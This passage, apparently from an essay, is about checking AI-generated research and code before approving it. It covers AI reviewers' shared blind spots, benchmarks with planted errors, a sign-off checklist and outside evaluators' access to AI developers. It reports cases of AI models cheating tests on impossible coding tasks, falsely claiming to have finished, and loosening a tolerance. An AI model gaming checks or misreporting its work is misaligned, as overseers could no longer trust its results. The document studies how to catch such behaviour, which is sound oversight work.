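Tentative evidence also comes from OpenAI, where one underlying model both writes code, as the coding agent Codex, and reviews it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the reviewer on bugs people had already identified. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. The two sets may have contained different kinds of bugs, so this doesn't show that the model had learned to avoid its own checks.

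Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. A human researcher is unlikely to make this mistake, but once someone has seen it, a simple script can check for it. They also cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. A reviewer who runs the original tests would catch many of these errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. The claim that errors will get harder to catch is a forecast, as is the claim about arguments nobody can follow.

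The last premise depends heavily on what the reviewer is approving. A bug in ordinary software often causes a visible failure that someone can fix, and Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted code changes now need later repairs. An error in a safety assessment for a very capable model may be impossible to correct later. The argument is therefore much stronger for safety assessments than for routine code changes.

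### One hundred planted errors

Benchmarks for automated peer review partly test whether AI systems' mistakes coincide. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The first set of errors was too easy to reveal differences between the systems. Litvak made it harder partly by deleting text that readers needed, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main outcome.

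The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one, Litvak had removed the study's preregistration details (a plan filed in advance) and a statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the psychologists reported only the results that worked, but no system raised this possibility. As with the clinical notes, the reviewers had nothing on the page to check. Litvak doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so we can't calculate the detection power for them.

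Litvak concludes that combining the systems is worthwhile because which errors they catch is only partly correlated. But the overlap is considerable. If the 11 systems on the leaderboard missed errors independently, there would be only about a 1.5% chance of any error escaping them all, but seven errors did. Three of the models, each from a different company, found 71, 60 and 42 errors. If their misses were independent, those three would have found about 93 between them, more than the 91 that all the general-purpose models found together.

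Some of this overlap must come from errors that are hard for anyone to find, including people, so it doesn't prove that AI reviewers have a special blind spot. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so someone buying reviews would do better to spend the money on a second model than on a second run.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and only about seven of those matched planted errors. The others could be real flaws in the original papers or mistakes by the model. At ten minutes per comment, a reviewer would need more than eight hours to check one paper's comments. Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors and the automated scoring, but mentions a similar test in eight fields, where the best system found 71.6% of the errors.

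*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tests a checker that uses GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in papers about AI, such as wrong formulas, and then uses it again to discard false alarms. The researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60.0% of them. It found 67% of the errors in mathematics but only 54% of the wrong cross-references. The researchers also checked its 316 flags in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). They had picked papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially serious, so the share of correct flags could differ in other papers.

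The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 published papers. If both rates applied to the whole collection, about 3.9 of those would be real, and the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes. Most of the mistakes it found were minor. Still, all these papers appeared at well-known conferences or in a journal, so AI-produced research doesn't have to be error-free to match published human research.

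Bianchi and colleagues told the checker to ignore experimental design, so it could have confirmed every calculation in the honesty paper without assessing whether the test measured honesty.

### Reviewers that open the code

Automation can also increase direct inspection, because AI reviewers will open files that human reviewers don't have time to open. Kim and colleagues found this when they compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers were agents that could open the supplementary files and the source code, which came with 74% of the papers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, without relying on whether the reviewers had recommended acceptance.

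In 28 comments, the scientists praised AI reviewers for inspecting code. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a paper's equations with the submitted program and showed that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the researchers had used. No other reviewer had checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism didn't regularly read code because "it would consume a substantial amount of time".

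The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. GPT-5.2 was wrong more often (86% of its criticisms were correct, against 92%), but its correct criticisms tended to matter more. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine. Kim and colleagues consider this limit a handicap, but it may have helped, because dropping the weakest points raises the share of good ones. The ratings also don't measure what share of the faults each reviewer found, because nobody knows how many faults the papers contained.

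The AI reviewers had access to every file but didn't keep track of them all. In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality study for not correcting a known bias, although the study described a procedure for doing so. Kim and colleagues explain that when the material gets too long, an agent summarises what it has read and loses details. So even an agent with access to the original may end up judging it from its own summary.

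Kim and colleagues also paired criticisms from two reviewers of the same paper. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from AI reviewers, compared with 3% of pairs from human reviewers. This supports the premise about shared mistakes, although short lists of major problems would overlap more than long lists even if the reviewers were no more alike.

OpenAI's experience with code also suggests that reviewers do better with more access. Most earlier automated reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems, with fewer false alarms, when it could read the whole repository and run the code. In the numerical routine, the changed line shows that an agent loosened a tolerance to 1%, but the requirement for six correct digits may be in another file.

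In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that the model reviewed every code change submitted to OpenAI's internal repositories. Few companies could afford to have engineers inspect every change that closely.

However, OpenAI deliberately gave up some detection power to avoid annoying its engineers. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to comment when this expression is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

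Suppose a possible fault has a 5% chance of being real and takes an hour to check, and the patience lost to a false alarm counts as another half hour. If the fault would take five hours to repair later, the net saving from reporting it is 0.25 − 1 − 0.475, or about −1.2 hours, so the reviewer should not report it. If the fault would invalidate a safety assessment and waste 100 hours, the net saving is about 3.5 hours. Someone signing off important work should therefore tell the checker to report doubtful problems too. A clean result on the everyday setting is weaker evidence that the work is sound, because the checker may have left such problems out.

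Trębacz said that people at OpenAI had already begun to rely on the automated review as proof that code was safe. Dismissing its comments too quickly is also a risk. Several times Trębacz thought a comment was wrong and found only after an hour's work that it was right.

### Before signing

Nobody seems to have tested a complete sign-off procedure, but the evidence supports something like the following:

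1. List the claims that the decision depends on. For the honesty paper, these include that false answers fell and that this makes the model more honest.
2. Demand the originals: every raw output, the exact version of the code, the test questions and grading instructions, the agent's transcript, and logs of all runs, including failed and abandoned ones. Get them from the systems that recorded them, not from copies the agent made.
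3. Count before reading. If the computing log shows 41 training runs and the paper describes three, ask about the other 38. Compare the number of questions with the number of answers.
4. Recalculate the main result from the raw outputs with a separate script. Then rerun the code on a clean machine, and try it on new questions. For a code change, run the tests as they were before the agent edited anything.
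5. Give all the files to checkers from at least two companies. Besides asking for errors, ask specific questions, such as "How many questions did each model decline?" If a checker says something is missing, search for it before believing the checker.
6. Personally read the outputs behind the main result, some failed runs, the grading instructions, and a random sample that includes items nobody flagged. Also read every passage that moves from a measurement to a conclusion.
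7. For a safety assessment, list the assumptions that several pieces of evidence share, and work out how much evidence would remain if each assumption were false.
8. Record what nobody checked, and limit the approval accordingly.

The record for the honesty paper might look like this:

| Claim | What the reviewer did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| False answers fell from 60 to 20 | Recounted them from the raw outputs | Confirmed |
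| The model became more honest | Counted refusals and read 50 answers | Not supported as stated |
| The result doesn't depend on a lucky run | Repeated one of three runs | Partly checked |
| The training data contained no test questions | Nothing, because the data were unavailable | Unchecked |

An unchecked claim may well be true. But if the company wants to release the model because of this paper, the last row matters, because a model that has seen the test could do well on it without being honest elsewhere. The reviewer could approve further experiments but not the release.

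If a reviewer has time for only two of these steps, the best two are probably recounting the main result from the raw outputs and comparing the paper with the full list of runs. Neither takes much expertise, and almost no check of the paper alone would reveal that the author reported only the best run.

### What outside assessors get to see

An outside assessor often can't demand the originals. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. The evidence for the review included five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. These are useful, but all of them are Anthropic's own accounts.

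Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered evaluators more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that it can't publish all its evidence because some is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Dmytro Syzov (2026) gives the detailed terms in an article for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that quotes the announcement at length. OpenAI followed in November with its pilot for four organisations. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, described their arrangements in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

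| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six people from METR | Apollo Research (six people), Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | On-site work within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Length | No end date announced | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
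| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their findings, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information |
| Openness about limits | METR can say whether it considers a redaction justified | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

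OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes it but argues that it breaks the promise. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, and this narrow scope may make the job manageable in six weeks. But a team confined to an agreed scope is less likely to find a problem nobody expected.

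Reviewers with better access can reach conclusions that differ from the developer's. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of its August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. For this review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had announced in October. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

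After METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in it. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not provide the redacted information because it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

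Assessors disagree about how much of the evidence the public needs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for assessors to try to verify or falsify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies don't yet make claims precise enough for this, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If so, even a very good assessor's verdict depends on private judgement, and other researchers need to see the evidence to dispute that verdict.

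When a company won't release the evidence, an assessor can at least publish a record like the one for the honesty paper, with a column for claims it accepted on the company's word. Parliament could then see which of METR's conclusions came from data METR had examined itself, without learning the secrets in the data.
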